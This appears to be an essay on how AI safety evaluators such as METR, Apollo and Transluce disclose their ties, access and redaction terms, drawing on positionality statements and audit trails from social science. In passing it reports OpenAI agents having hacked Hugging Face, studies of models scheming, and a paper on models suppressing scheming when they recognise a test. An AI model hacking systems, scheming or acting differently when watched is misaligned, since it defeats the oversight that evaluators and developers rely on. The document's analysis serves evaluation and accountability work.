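METR is a nonprofit that tests AI agents and assesses whether their developers might lose control of them. The survey included three METR reports, all of which scored zero for integrity. METR's 2026 assessments disclose much more about who did the work and what the developer let them see.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an August investigation into how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators give their names and affiliations. Wijk and Cotra were METR staff, and Greenblatt was on the staff of Redwood Research and working for METR under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying events between 7 and 13 July. These details help a reader judge how thorough the investigation could have been. The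 investigators also state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR gives the exact dates of the assessment, 16 February to 16 March, so a reader who knows that a developer has since built a stronger model can discount the findings. This partly makes up for a gap in earlier reports, which gave no criteria for when their findings would become obsolete.

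METR also reviews risk reports that developers write about their own models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text, and METR assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. This gave readers an outside opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR thought the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied in part on a staff survey that had too small a sample and counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thus made clear how much of its judgment was based on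 Anthropic's evidence and how much on other sources.

METR published the review in two versions, one assessing the risk report as first received and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also drew on private material from their earlier review, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced their conclusions.

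In November, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers charge for using a model), most of which METR used for data analysis.

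METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also showed how much the result depended on its own analytical choices. One benchmark gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. This range helps readers judge whether another team would have reached the same answer, without needing biographical details about the evaluators.

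Readers can check much less of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

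Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on METR's judgment about evidence they can't see, and they have little way of telling how a team with different expectations would have interpreted it.

METR may well disclose more than other evaluators, so its reports are better evidence of what an evaluator can disclose than of what most do. They also show that an evaluator can report its staffing, dates, payment and redaction terms without revealing how a model works, so confidentiality is a weaker reason to omit these details than it might seem.

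### Who pays, who chooses and who can redact

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with a small part coming from a contract with the European AI Office. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. However, it uses significant amounts of free tokens from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Its policy is to limit conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain.

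Free tokens are hard to classify. They don't pay anyone's salary, but an evaluator that lost them would have to buy tokens or do less work. Someone who asks only whether a developer paid for an evaluation will overlook free tokens.

Developers set most of the other terms. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The company reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the material and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which means, for instance, that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

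EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. That makes complete operational independence difficult, though probably no one could examine a company's internal systems without some help from it.

A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme of embedded assessments, meaning assessments by outsiders who work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods (waiting times when someone moves between jobs), dispute resolution and publication. The main terms compare as follows:

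| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

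In both cases the company selected its own examiners. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but banks don't choose their regulators. Anthropic also keeps considerable control over redaction because it decides what falls within the predefined categories. The terms that apply to a particular report may differ from those a company announces, so each report needs to state its own. For METR's November assessment, which began two months before the October announcement, Anthropic's right to redact covered all non-public information.

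*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes, before the work starts, what Transluce's staff will examine, what they expect to publish and the rules they will work under. They will spend six weeks at OpenAI, reviewing how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. This advance description will make it easier for readers to check later whether those conditions held, and to notice if Transluce publishes on a narrower question than planned.

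Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or human control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work as essential, and calls this "meta-transparency". It also lists earlier joint research with OpenAI, including a test of training methods that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. That experience should help Apollo's staff know where to look, but it may also make them less inclined to question methods they helped to study. Because the joint work is listed, readers can at least consider both possibilities.

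Delays before publication also affect what readers learn. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense if a finding would help an attacker. But by the time the report appears, the company may have fixed the problem, and readers may underestimate how long it lasted. Evaluators could prevent that by giving the date of each serious finding as well as the date of publication.

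Some researchers think OpenAI's programme is too restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not met that commitment, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI did all this voluntarily. The weakness of voluntary access is that the company can stop granting it.

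A company can also give up some control over an evaluation without giving evaluators more of its confidential information. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. This prevents a developer from training its model to answer them. It would be worth reporting in any evaluation whether the developer knew the test beforehand.

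### What rules and proposals ask evaluators to disclose

Brundage and colleagues make the most demanding proposal. They want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

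Companies would still be able to correct factual errors before publication, but not to unduly influence the conclusions. These can be hard to separate in practice, since an objection to how an auditor describes a test may be a factual correction, an attempt to soften the result, or both. Publishing two versions of a review with a list of the differences, as METR did in May, lets readers judge for themselves.

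Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which show how much an auditor had to rely on the company's own information. An auditor who reports the level therefore discloses something important about its position. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the techniques for doing this don't yet exist.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum information that evaluators should disclose. Under this guidance, evaluators should describe their relationship with the developer and their interests in the evaluation, so that readers can consider possible biases and decide whether they need further independent testing.

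The guidance is more detailed about graders. When an AI model does the grading, evaluators should give its version and prompt and explain how far humans checked its answers. When people do the grading, evaluators should share the graders' instructions. This would fill one of the worst gaps in dataset documentation, which often doesn't identify the person who defined a label. But the ministry doesn't ask about the graders' training or expertise, or about what the evaluators expected to find.

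It also advises evaluators to withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, and to share different amounts with the public, governments and developers. Disclosing an evaluator's funding and relationship with the developer rarely creates this risk, so the public version should include both.

European regulators considered asking for more information about evaluators' qualifications. Staufer and colleagues examined the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from March 2025. Under that draft, developers would send the European AI Office a report on each model that described the evaluators' expertise and background, as well as their methods and resources. The draft also seemed to require checks for conflicts of interest among external evaluators, but developers did not have to describe the conflicts in the report, so a regulator might not learn that an evaluator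 used to work for the developer.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to MINT Research, the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries from January 2028. These companies will no longer be able to go without an outside auditor, but they will still commission the audits themselves. Readers of a summary will learn little from the word "independent" unless they also know who the auditor was and what ties it had to the company.

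### Independence rules and reflexivity

Most of these proposals concern auditors' independence. They restrict who may audit a company, or give readers enough information to judge whether an auditor should have been allowed to do the audit. Reflexivity would also require auditors to explain how their position affected their work.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and praises METR's candour, but argues that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic. Gyges points out that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also objects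 that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

The second objection is about power, and METR could not answer it with any disclosure. The first is more complicated because few people know enough about frontier models to assess them, and many of those people know one another. A strict rule against social ties might exclude much of the available expertise. If METR's staff do the work anyway, disclosing only that ties exist makes readers suspicious without helping them decide which findings to doubt. It would help to know whether the people who interviewed Anthropic employees were friends with them, and whether someone without such ties checked the conclusions.

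Independence rules also tend to guard only against leniency towards the company, but evaluators may have reasons to lean the other way. METR's stated mission includes finding evidence about AI risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it warns on its website that humanity could lose control of AI. This position is reasonable and probably drew many of its staff to the job, but it could make them readier to see rapid progress in ambiguous data. In its November assessment, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Rules about equity or donations wouldn't address the possible influence of evaluators' views on such estimates. Evaluators could address it by recording their estimates before seeing the company's data and publishing them beside the final ones.

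Reflexivity can't replace independence rules either. An evaluator whose income depends on a developer might describe that dependence thoughtfully, but the money could still affect the result, as funding has in other areas of research. It would be better for someone other than the developer to pay the evaluator.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss of control is too immature for anyone to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. If the evidence is public, critics with other expectations can interpret it for themselves, so it matters less who the original evaluators were. When a developer redacts most of the important evidence, readers have to decide how far to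 trust the people who saw it, which requires knowing much more about them than their names and employer.

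## Positionality statements

A positionality statement is a passage in which a publication's authors describe their position and, at best, explain how it affected the work. It is probably the easiest reflexive practice to copy from qualitative research, because authors can write one in an afternoon after the study is over. Many computing researchers have started writing these statements, with mixed results, and AI evaluators can learn from their examples what to include to help readers.

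### The four parts of a complete statement

A complete positionality statement gives a fact about the author, a decision or stage of the work that the fact may have affected, the direction of the effect, and what the author did about it. Most statements give only the fact about the author.

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study about disability and the memory of AI assistants, has a statement with all four parts. The first author is a wheelchair user who relies on AI assistants every day and told participants so, usually early in the session. The researchers believe that participants spoke more frankly about their frustrations and about prejudice because they were talking to someone from their own community. They also see a risk that she led participants, since she sometimes offered her own experiences as examples when a question got little response. They therefore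 treat the design ideas she put to participants as hers, so that readers know where those ideas came from.

The same structure works for an AI evaluation. Take an invented evaluator, Joan Petrie, who works for an independent organisation and is testing whether a new model can help someone break into a company's network. The test has 20 tasks. Petrie used to work for the model's developer, and her complete statement might contain the following:

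| Part | Petrie's statement |
|---|---|
| Fact | Petrie worked on the developer's security team for four years and owns no shares in the company. |
| Decision | She decided when to stop trying new prompts on a task and record a failure. |
| Direction | She thinks highly of her former colleagues' safeguards, so she may have given up too early, which would make the model look safer than it is. |
| Response | A colleague with no ties to the developer spent the same amount of time again on the 15 tasks that Petrie had recorded as failures. The model completed two of them, so the team reports both totals, five and seven out of 20. |

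If Petrie gives only the fact that she used to work for the company, some readers will assume that she went easy on it. Others will assume that she knows its systems and got more out of the model than a stranger could. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither helps readers interpret a score of five out of 20. With the other three parts, readers know that the score may be too low and roughly by how much. They still can't be sure that Petrie's loyalty was the cause, because the second evaluator had extra time, which Petrie could also mention.

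Authors may find it hard to connect a fact about themselves to the decisions it affects. It would help to ask, as *Improving transparency in conservation social science research* suggests, which of their attributes may shape their research decisions and outcomes. They can leave out any attribute that doesn't lead to a decision. This is much like Maton's test of whether a disclosure helps the reader judge the claim, except that authors can apply it to themselves before they publish.

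### What computing researchers write

The best evidence on how computing researchers use these statements comes from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Its programme chairs recommended in 2024 that authors include a positionality statement, and many more began to do so. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) analysed every statement at the conference from 2018 to 2024. Some were thoughtful. In others, authors disclosed their identities without discussing the effect on the research, or used their identity to excuse choices of method. The paper also found a notable lack of reflection on how working in industry might affect the research.

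*WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) illustrates the first problem. It analysed 416 FAccT papers to find out how far the conference depends on Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. In the positionality statement, the authors place themselves in the United Kingdom, identify as men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, and list their fields. Their nationalities could easily matter in a study of Western dominance, for instance by affecting which countries they thought of as Western or how surprising they found the results. But the statement doesn't connect the nationalities to any part of the analysis, so readers have to guess the connection.

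Excuses are harder to recognise, because an excuse can look like a well-developed statement. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviews how researchers use imagined futures to study technology. The team describes itself as predominantly not Black, Indigenous or people of colour. It gives this as its reason for reporting how marginalised communities use scenarios, with direct quotations where appropriate, and not making recommendations about that use. Most authors don't link a fact about themselves to a decision in this way. However, any team could decide to report without recommending, and would need to defend that decision on its merits. Audit reports could easily have the same problem. For example, evaluators might write that they did not test for biological risks because none of them is a biologist, when they could have hired one.

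For audits, the silence about industry is the most worrying of the three findings. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) partly breaks it by disclosing that some of its six authors work for an industry research organisation whose parent company develops the kind of AI system they criticise. The paper also states their conviction that anti-Blackness is a structural condition and not a by-product of flawed datasets, and explains that this conviction shaped how they coded the texts and what they noticed in them. It does not explain how their employment affected the work, so it is unclear whether they softened any criticism or whether inside knowledge made it sharper. Petrie's former job raises the same question, as does every evaluation that a developer performs on its own model.

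The conference's rules may make this harder to fix. ACM FAccT (2026) defines the positionality statement as a short account of how authors' background and experiences inform or shape the work. Funding and outside affiliations go in a separate section on competing interests, where authors only have to note them. An author who follows the instructions will therefore discuss how a childhood abroad affected the work but only list an employer. Both sections are optional, but authors must declare whether they used generative AI in preparing the paper, even for grammar. The conference can reject a paper without review if they don't.

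Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, has a similar record. Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, reviewed statements in 11 years of papers from CHI, a leading conference in the field, and surveyed 75 researchers. They found that authors seldom use the statements to discuss how their position influenced the research, and that researchers often regard them as box-ticking. Authors also tend to write them only for more sensitive topics. That habit may explain why someone who tests a model's hacking ability would never think to write one, even though the test result may depend heavily on personal judgment.

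*Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) covers 88 papers on one such sensitive topic, and only 23% of them reported the researchers' positionality, according to de Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024) in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*. Most of those statements were brief, and most of the papers did not discuss how the researchers' position might have affected the research.

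De Sousa and colleagues looked for positionality statements in software engineering, a field whose habits are closer to those of AI evaluators. They searched 131 studies of diversity in the field, published up to May 2020, and found neither "positionality" nor "reflexivity" in any of them. One paper had a section headed "Position Statement", in which the researchers said their team included Black women with long experience of the topic but did not discuss any bias that might result. Four others dealt with positionality indirectly. In a study of how gender affects perceptions of performance, for example, the researchers admitted that they might have interpreted responses in a biased way. They explained that several of them had evaluated the data and that the team consisted of two women and two men, but did not say which direction the bias might take.

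De Sousa and colleagues also surveyed 285 authors of these studies, and 21 replied. Most of them applied the idea implicitly, without writing a statement. Two obstacles to such statements were anonymous peer review, which requires authors to hide who they are, and the field's belief in its own objectivity. Evaluators also face the obstacle of perceived objectivity, since a score out of 20 looks objective. Anonymity isn't an obstacle for them, because the organisation's name is usually on the cover of an audit report.

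Some AI researchers instruct a language model to play people of various ages, jobs or nationalities, and then draw conclusions from its answers. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed such studies from leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 and found no acknowledgement of positionality in any of them. It recommends that researchers add positionality statements and funding disclosures that discuss how far the results generalise.

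Researchers who know positionality statements well are often unsure about them. Poole and Todd-Diaz (2026), in *‘Ugh, it’s a difficult topic’*, surveyed 213 people in information and library science, who named 10 strengths of the statements and 12 weaknesses. They valued positionality itself but were deeply ambivalent about the statements. In a second survey, *In the end, people are people* (Poole and Todd-Diaz, 2026), 62 archivists gave similar answers. Most saw benefits such as transparency, but most also had concerns, including inauthenticity, loss of privacy and extra work. Respondents who cared more about positionality were more likely to find the statements useful, but respondents saw drawbacks regardless of how much they valued positionality.

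### Objections and replies

Savolainen, Casey and McBrayer (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, argue that researchers should avoid positionality statements altogether. They consider a credible statement impossible because an author's position also limits what the author can notice about it. If Petrie doesn't realise that she trusts her former colleagues, she won't mention it. According to Glessmer's (2024) blog summary, they compare this with financial conflicts of interest, which most journals require authors to disclose on the grounds that financial motives are too strong to rely on authors' self-reflection.

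*Positionality statements in science* (Karhulahti, 2024) defends the statements by comparing a researcher to an instrument. Biologists and physicists describe their equipment, and a researcher who decides which parts of a conversation to write down is part of the equipment too. Karhulahti regards an author's account of a possible influence as a hypothesis that may be wrong, since authors will overlook some influences and imagine others. Readers can't fully verify what authors write about themselves, but the same is true of reports of excluded data, and nobody concludes that authors should stop providing those.

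This reply is convincing for only some of what a statement might contain. Petrie's employment history is a matter of record, and if she wrote down a forecast before the test, anyone can compare it with the result. But nobody can check a sentence such as "we approached the evaluation with an open mind", and a biased evaluator could write it sincerely. The objection is a good reason to fill a statement with things other people can check.

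Savolainen and colleagues also consider the statements unnecessary. They think science reduces bias through open competition between researchers, and that scholars' biographical details have little to do with it. They would rather insist on transparent and rigorous methods. Pownall and Cordoba, by contrast, argue that positionality statements are relevant to all research, including quantitative research, because people choose the questions, data and analysis. They concede that many statements are tokenistic.

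Who is right depends largely on whether competitors can repeat the work. If an evaluator runs a public set of questions on a model that anyone can use, a sceptic can repeat the test, and Savolainen and colleagues have the better case. Their case is much weaker for work like METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where critics can't see most of the important evidence. Full transparency would still be better than a positionality statement, but it isn't available in these cases.

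A related complaint is that a person's group identity tells readers little about their biases. Defenders of the practice largely agree. Karhulahti calls it a misunderstanding that authors must choose identities as if from a shopping list, and gives the example of a psychiatric interview study, where it probably matters whether the researcher has clinical training. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* suggests that researchers' political beliefs, training and assumptions about knowledge may sometimes help readers more than their identities do. In a safety evaluation, it is easy to see how an evaluator's ten years as a professional hacker would affect a count of completed hacking tasks, but hard to see how their ethnicity would.

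Finally, Savolainen and colleagues object that personal disclosures undermine the norms that keep research impartial. Readers are supposed to judge a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it. Schroeder and colleagues, who want to improve the practice rather than abolish it, similarly worry that if a statement discloses an identity without explaining how it affected the research, readers may rely on stereotypes to guess what someone from that group thinks. An audit report that described an evaluator only as "a former army officer" would invite such guesses. Authors can reduce the guessing by explaining the effect themselves. FAccT prevents reviewers from guessing this way by keeping positionality statements out of the anonymous version they read, but reviewers then can't ask authors to improve the statements.

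Disclosure is also riskier for some people than for others. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) reports critics' warnings that compulsory statements could force researchers to expose a stigmatised part of their identity and so do lasting damage to their lives and careers. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024), a review of research from the perspective of neurodiversity, limits this risk by stating that at least one of its authors is neurodivergent, without saying who or how many. It adds that nobody should have to reveal this in every publication. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* allows similar solutions, such as giving numbers for the whole team or writing in general terms about "lived experience".

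These solutions protect people less well in small teams, where colleagues may well guess who is meant. Also, once most authors disclose something, the few who don't will stand out. Both Karhulahti and Singh and colleagues conclude that authors should decide for themselves what to include, and Karhulahti opposes making the statements compulsory. But the computing conference ACM RESPECT requires them because, according to its *AI Statement*, all knowledge is socially situated.

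It seems right to let authors decide whether to disclose details of their personal identity, but not whether to disclose financial interests. Readers usually lose nothing when an evaluator keeps a disability private, but they need to know if an evaluator owns shares in the developer, and that evaluator has a strong reason not to tell them. Disclosure in an audit report could be compulsory for financial and professional ties and voluntary for everything else.

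Some critics object that positionality statements are too comfortable for the people who write them. In global health and bioethics, scholars often acknowledge their privilege at the start of a paper. Subramani (2026), in *Complicity or accountability?*, argues that a thin statement can help them feel morally innocent while they keep the advantages they have acknowledged. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, suggest that such statements can even reinforce the hierarchies they describe. The argument concerns colonialism and doesn't transfer directly to AI companies, but a developer could similarly admit in a system card that it has a commercial interest in finding its model safe, appear candid, and run the evaluation exactly as it would have otherwise. Only the fourth part of the statement, which describes what the authors did about that interest,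 would reveal that the evaluation hadn't changed.

Positionality statements remain in dispute. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026), published in *Theory & Psychology* in May, criticises the assumptions behind the practice and examines the concept of positionality itself. A bare list of identities does rest on the large assumption that these characteristics influenced the work in a way readers can infer. Authors who name one decision and the direction in which their characteristics influenced it assume much less, and they make a claim that others could show to be wrong.

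### How disclosure affects advisers and readers

Supporters of positionality statements expect disclosure to help readers adjust for bias, while critics expect it to prejudice them. Experiments on other kinds of disclosure partly support the critics.

The best-known experiment on conflicts of interest is Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with the help of an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was high. Those who had to disclose this arrangement exaggerated more than those who could keep it secret. Participants who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were less accurate than those of participants who were not told. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount,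 and that warning participants made them feel freer to mislead.

Unlike these advisers, evaluators have reputations to protect, and a developer's critics may examine their work for years. But the experiment shows a danger in only disclosing a conflict, because participants learned which way their adviser might lean but couldn't tell how far. Petrie's second evaluator gives readers at least some idea of the size of the problem. The experiment also suggests that conflicts should be restricted as well as disclosed, since people who disclose may behave worse.

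*When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021) came closer to testing a positionality statement, with two online experiments in Germany and 621 participants in total. Each participant read a short research proposal by an invented Dr Lohr. In the first experiment, Lohr planned to study reactions to queer employees at work and mentioned either being or not being homosexual and personally affected by the research. In the second, Lohr planned to study perceptions of vegans and was either vegan or not. Participants then rated how trustworthy Lohr was and how credible the future findings would be, on scales from 1 to 6.

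The effect of the disclosure depended on what participants already thought about the topic. In the first experiment, participants gave the personally affected Lohr a slightly higher average rating for trustworthiness (4.92 against 4.66), but average credibility ratings hardly differed. Participants with very positive attitudes to LGBTQ issues found the affected researcher more trustworthy and the research more credible. Those with less positive attitudes expected the affected researcher's findings to be less credible. In the second experiment, disclosing that the researcher was vegan made no overall difference, because it raised trust among participants who liked veganism and lowered it among those who didn't. Participants extended these judgments to the whole field of research on veganism.

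The effects were modest, with the interaction between disclosure and attitude explaining 3% to 7% of the variation in ratings. The samples were also unusual, since about three-quarters of participants were women and most were students or graduates. Participants reported their attitudes only after reading the proposal, so the proposal might have influenced those attitudes. When the researchers asked for opinions in the second experiment, 48% of those who answered were negative about Lohr's personal involvement, most often because they feared bias, and 17% were positive. Yet their ratings did not show an overall loss of trust.

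If AI works the same way, a statement about evaluators' beliefs could divide readers further. Suppose a team discloses that most of its members took the job because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Readers with the same fear may trust the team more, and readers who think it exaggerated may dismiss the report before reading the results. Neither group would be using the information to correct for bias. This is a reason to attach the belief to something readers can check, such as a forecast, rather than to hide it, since readers may discover it anyway.

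Altenmüller and colleagues did not test whether disclosure is better than silence, because Lohr disclosed something in both versions, either being affected or not being affected. Lohr also did not explain how the personal connection might influence the study or what precautions would follow, so the experiments tested only the first part of a four-part statement. No published experiment appears to have tested positionality statements themselves, for instance by giving readers the same paper with no statement, a list of identities or a complete four-part statement. Schroeder and colleagues call for empirical tests of measures meant to encourage reflexivity. Running such an experiment with audit reports would be cheap and useful. It could measure whether readers come closer to the right conclusion, which matters more than whether they trust the evaluator.

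### A positionality statement about evidence

At least one paper on frontier evaluations already has a positionality paragraph, and it contains nothing about its authors' identities. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, examine what happens to a safety claim when a model behaves differently in a test from how it behaves in ordinary use. They define the difference for a given behaviour as

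ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often the model shows the behaviour under test-like conditions and P_D is how often it does so under conditions like those of real use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and someone claims on this basis that it will scheme at most 10% of the time in real use. If other evidence suggests that ED is about −20 percentage points, because the model suppresses scheming when it recognises a test, the real rate is 5 + 20 = 25%, and the claim is false.

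The researchers apply this framework to published incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the paragraph headed "Positionality and evidence base", they say they relied entirely on what AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute chose to publish. They describe these publications as "strategic acts by labs whose internal evidence is not fully observable" and accept that their analysis inherits any selection bias in them. They treat the material as the best available, but not as neutral or complete.

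This still counts as positionality, because the researchers are outside the companies and can see only what the companies release. The paragraph has most of the four parts. The fact it discloses is that the researchers depend on public material. This affected which cases they could analyse, since they chose incidents that the companies had described in enough detail. In response, they limit their conclusions and recommend that future studies measure the difference directly, ideally with independent auditors.

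Vishwarupe and colleagues leave out the direction of the bias, which isn't obvious. Companies may withhold their most embarrassing incidents, which would make the problem look smaller in the public record than it is. They may also prefer to publish striking cases of models that recognise tests, because these make interesting research, and this could make the problem look more common than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues could have described both possibilities in two sentences. The direction matters in their own formula. If ED were +20 points instead of −20, a behaviour that appeared in 25% of tests would appear in only 5% of real use, and a claim that had seemed too optimistic would be true.

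The paragraph also doesn't mention the researchers' own interests. All four work at the University of Oxford, and they presumably hope others will adopt the auditing procedure they propose. Readers might want to know whether any of them had financial or professional ties to the companies whose incidents they chose. Elsewhere in the same statement, they are frank about how their procedure could go wrong, warning in particular that if a developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, its audit could authorise whatever the developer was already prepared to authorise.

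Evaluators should find this kind of paragraph easier to write than a personal one, because it doesn't expose anyone's private life, applies to teams of any size, and covers something that directly limits the conclusions. Its content can also vary with the access terms, since an evaluator who saw internal records but could not publish them has a different blind spot from one who saw only public documents.

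### Contents that suit an audit report

The contents of a useful statement depend on the evaluation, but some are worth including almost every time.

| Content | When to include it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and professional ties to the developer or its competitors | Always, and not at the evaluator's discretion | Readers can check them, and people with strong conflicts have reason to stay silent |
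| Expertise in the threat, and important gaps in it | Always | An inexperienced team may underestimate what a model can do |
| Evidence the evaluators could not see, and how it might change the result | Always | It limits what anyone can conclude |
| What the evaluators expected to find | Whenever the result depends on judgment | Readers can compare a dated forecast with the result |
| General beliefs about AI risk | When they may have affected a particular decision, preferably for the team as a whole | On their own, they may only confirm readers' existing opinions |
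| Gender, ethnicity, health and similar details | Only if the person agrees and the detail bears on a particular decision | They seldom affect the result and can harm the person |

The last row has exceptions. If evaluators study how a model treats people who ask about a disability, experience of that disability may help them notice patronising answers. If they judge whether a model's replies in Yoruba are dangerous, readers need to know whether anyone on the team speaks Yoruba well. Even then, the report can usually state the relevant ability without the identity, as in "Two native speakers graded the replies."

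FAccT has produced a good model for the first row. In April 2022, its executive committee published a disclosure of its members' funding and interests over the previous 36 months, with an entry for each person. All the members also stated that they acted in an individual capacity and had not received instructions about their decisions from any employer or funder (ACM FAccT, 2022). Evaluators could make a similar declaration about the developer. If the developer did ask them to change a conclusion, they could instead describe the request and what they did about it. The fixed period also helps, because someone who left the developer last month could truthfully declare "no current conflicts".

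For studies with many authors, Karhulahti suggests a survey with fixed answers in place of hundreds of separate positionality statements. An evaluation organisation could ask its staff the same few questions about past employers, relevant experience and expected results, and publish the totals. This would give individuals some protection, but it wouldn't explain how the group made its decisions.

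Where the statement appears also matters. FAccT puts positionality statements at the end of the paper with the acknowledgements, where readers who want only the results will miss them. In an audit report that covers several risks, Petrie's history with the developer's security team is relevant to the hacking tasks but probably not to a test of biological knowledge. Each disclosure would be better placed beside the result it might affect, with a short list of financial ties at the front.

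A positionality statement can be short. Petrie's is about a hundred words, including the description of her colleague's check. But she couldn't have written it after the evaluation if nobody had noted which tasks she abandoned, how long she spent on each, and when her colleague took over.

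## Reflexive journals and audit trails

Petrie's statement depends on notes that someone made during the evaluation. Qualitative researchers keep such notes in a reflexive journal, a dated record of their decisions, expectations and reactions. The journal is part of the audit trail, the records an outsider would need to trace a conclusion back to the data.

### The journal, the trail and the inquiry audit

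The best-known version of these practices comes from the education researchers Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln. In *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries* (1981), Guba complained that qualitative researchers took sensible precautions by intuition but had never codified them, so journal editors had little basis for judging the work. Lincoln and Guba set out a fuller system in their book *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985).

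The journal in that system has three parts, which the researcher updates daily or as needed: a schedule of the study's practical arrangements; a personal diary for reactions, values and guesses about what the study is finding; and a log of decisions about method, with the reason for each. Because the parts are separate, an outsider can read the decisions without reading the researcher's private reactions, such as irritation with a participant. But if the researcher cut an interview short because of that irritation, the log is misleading unless it includes that reason.

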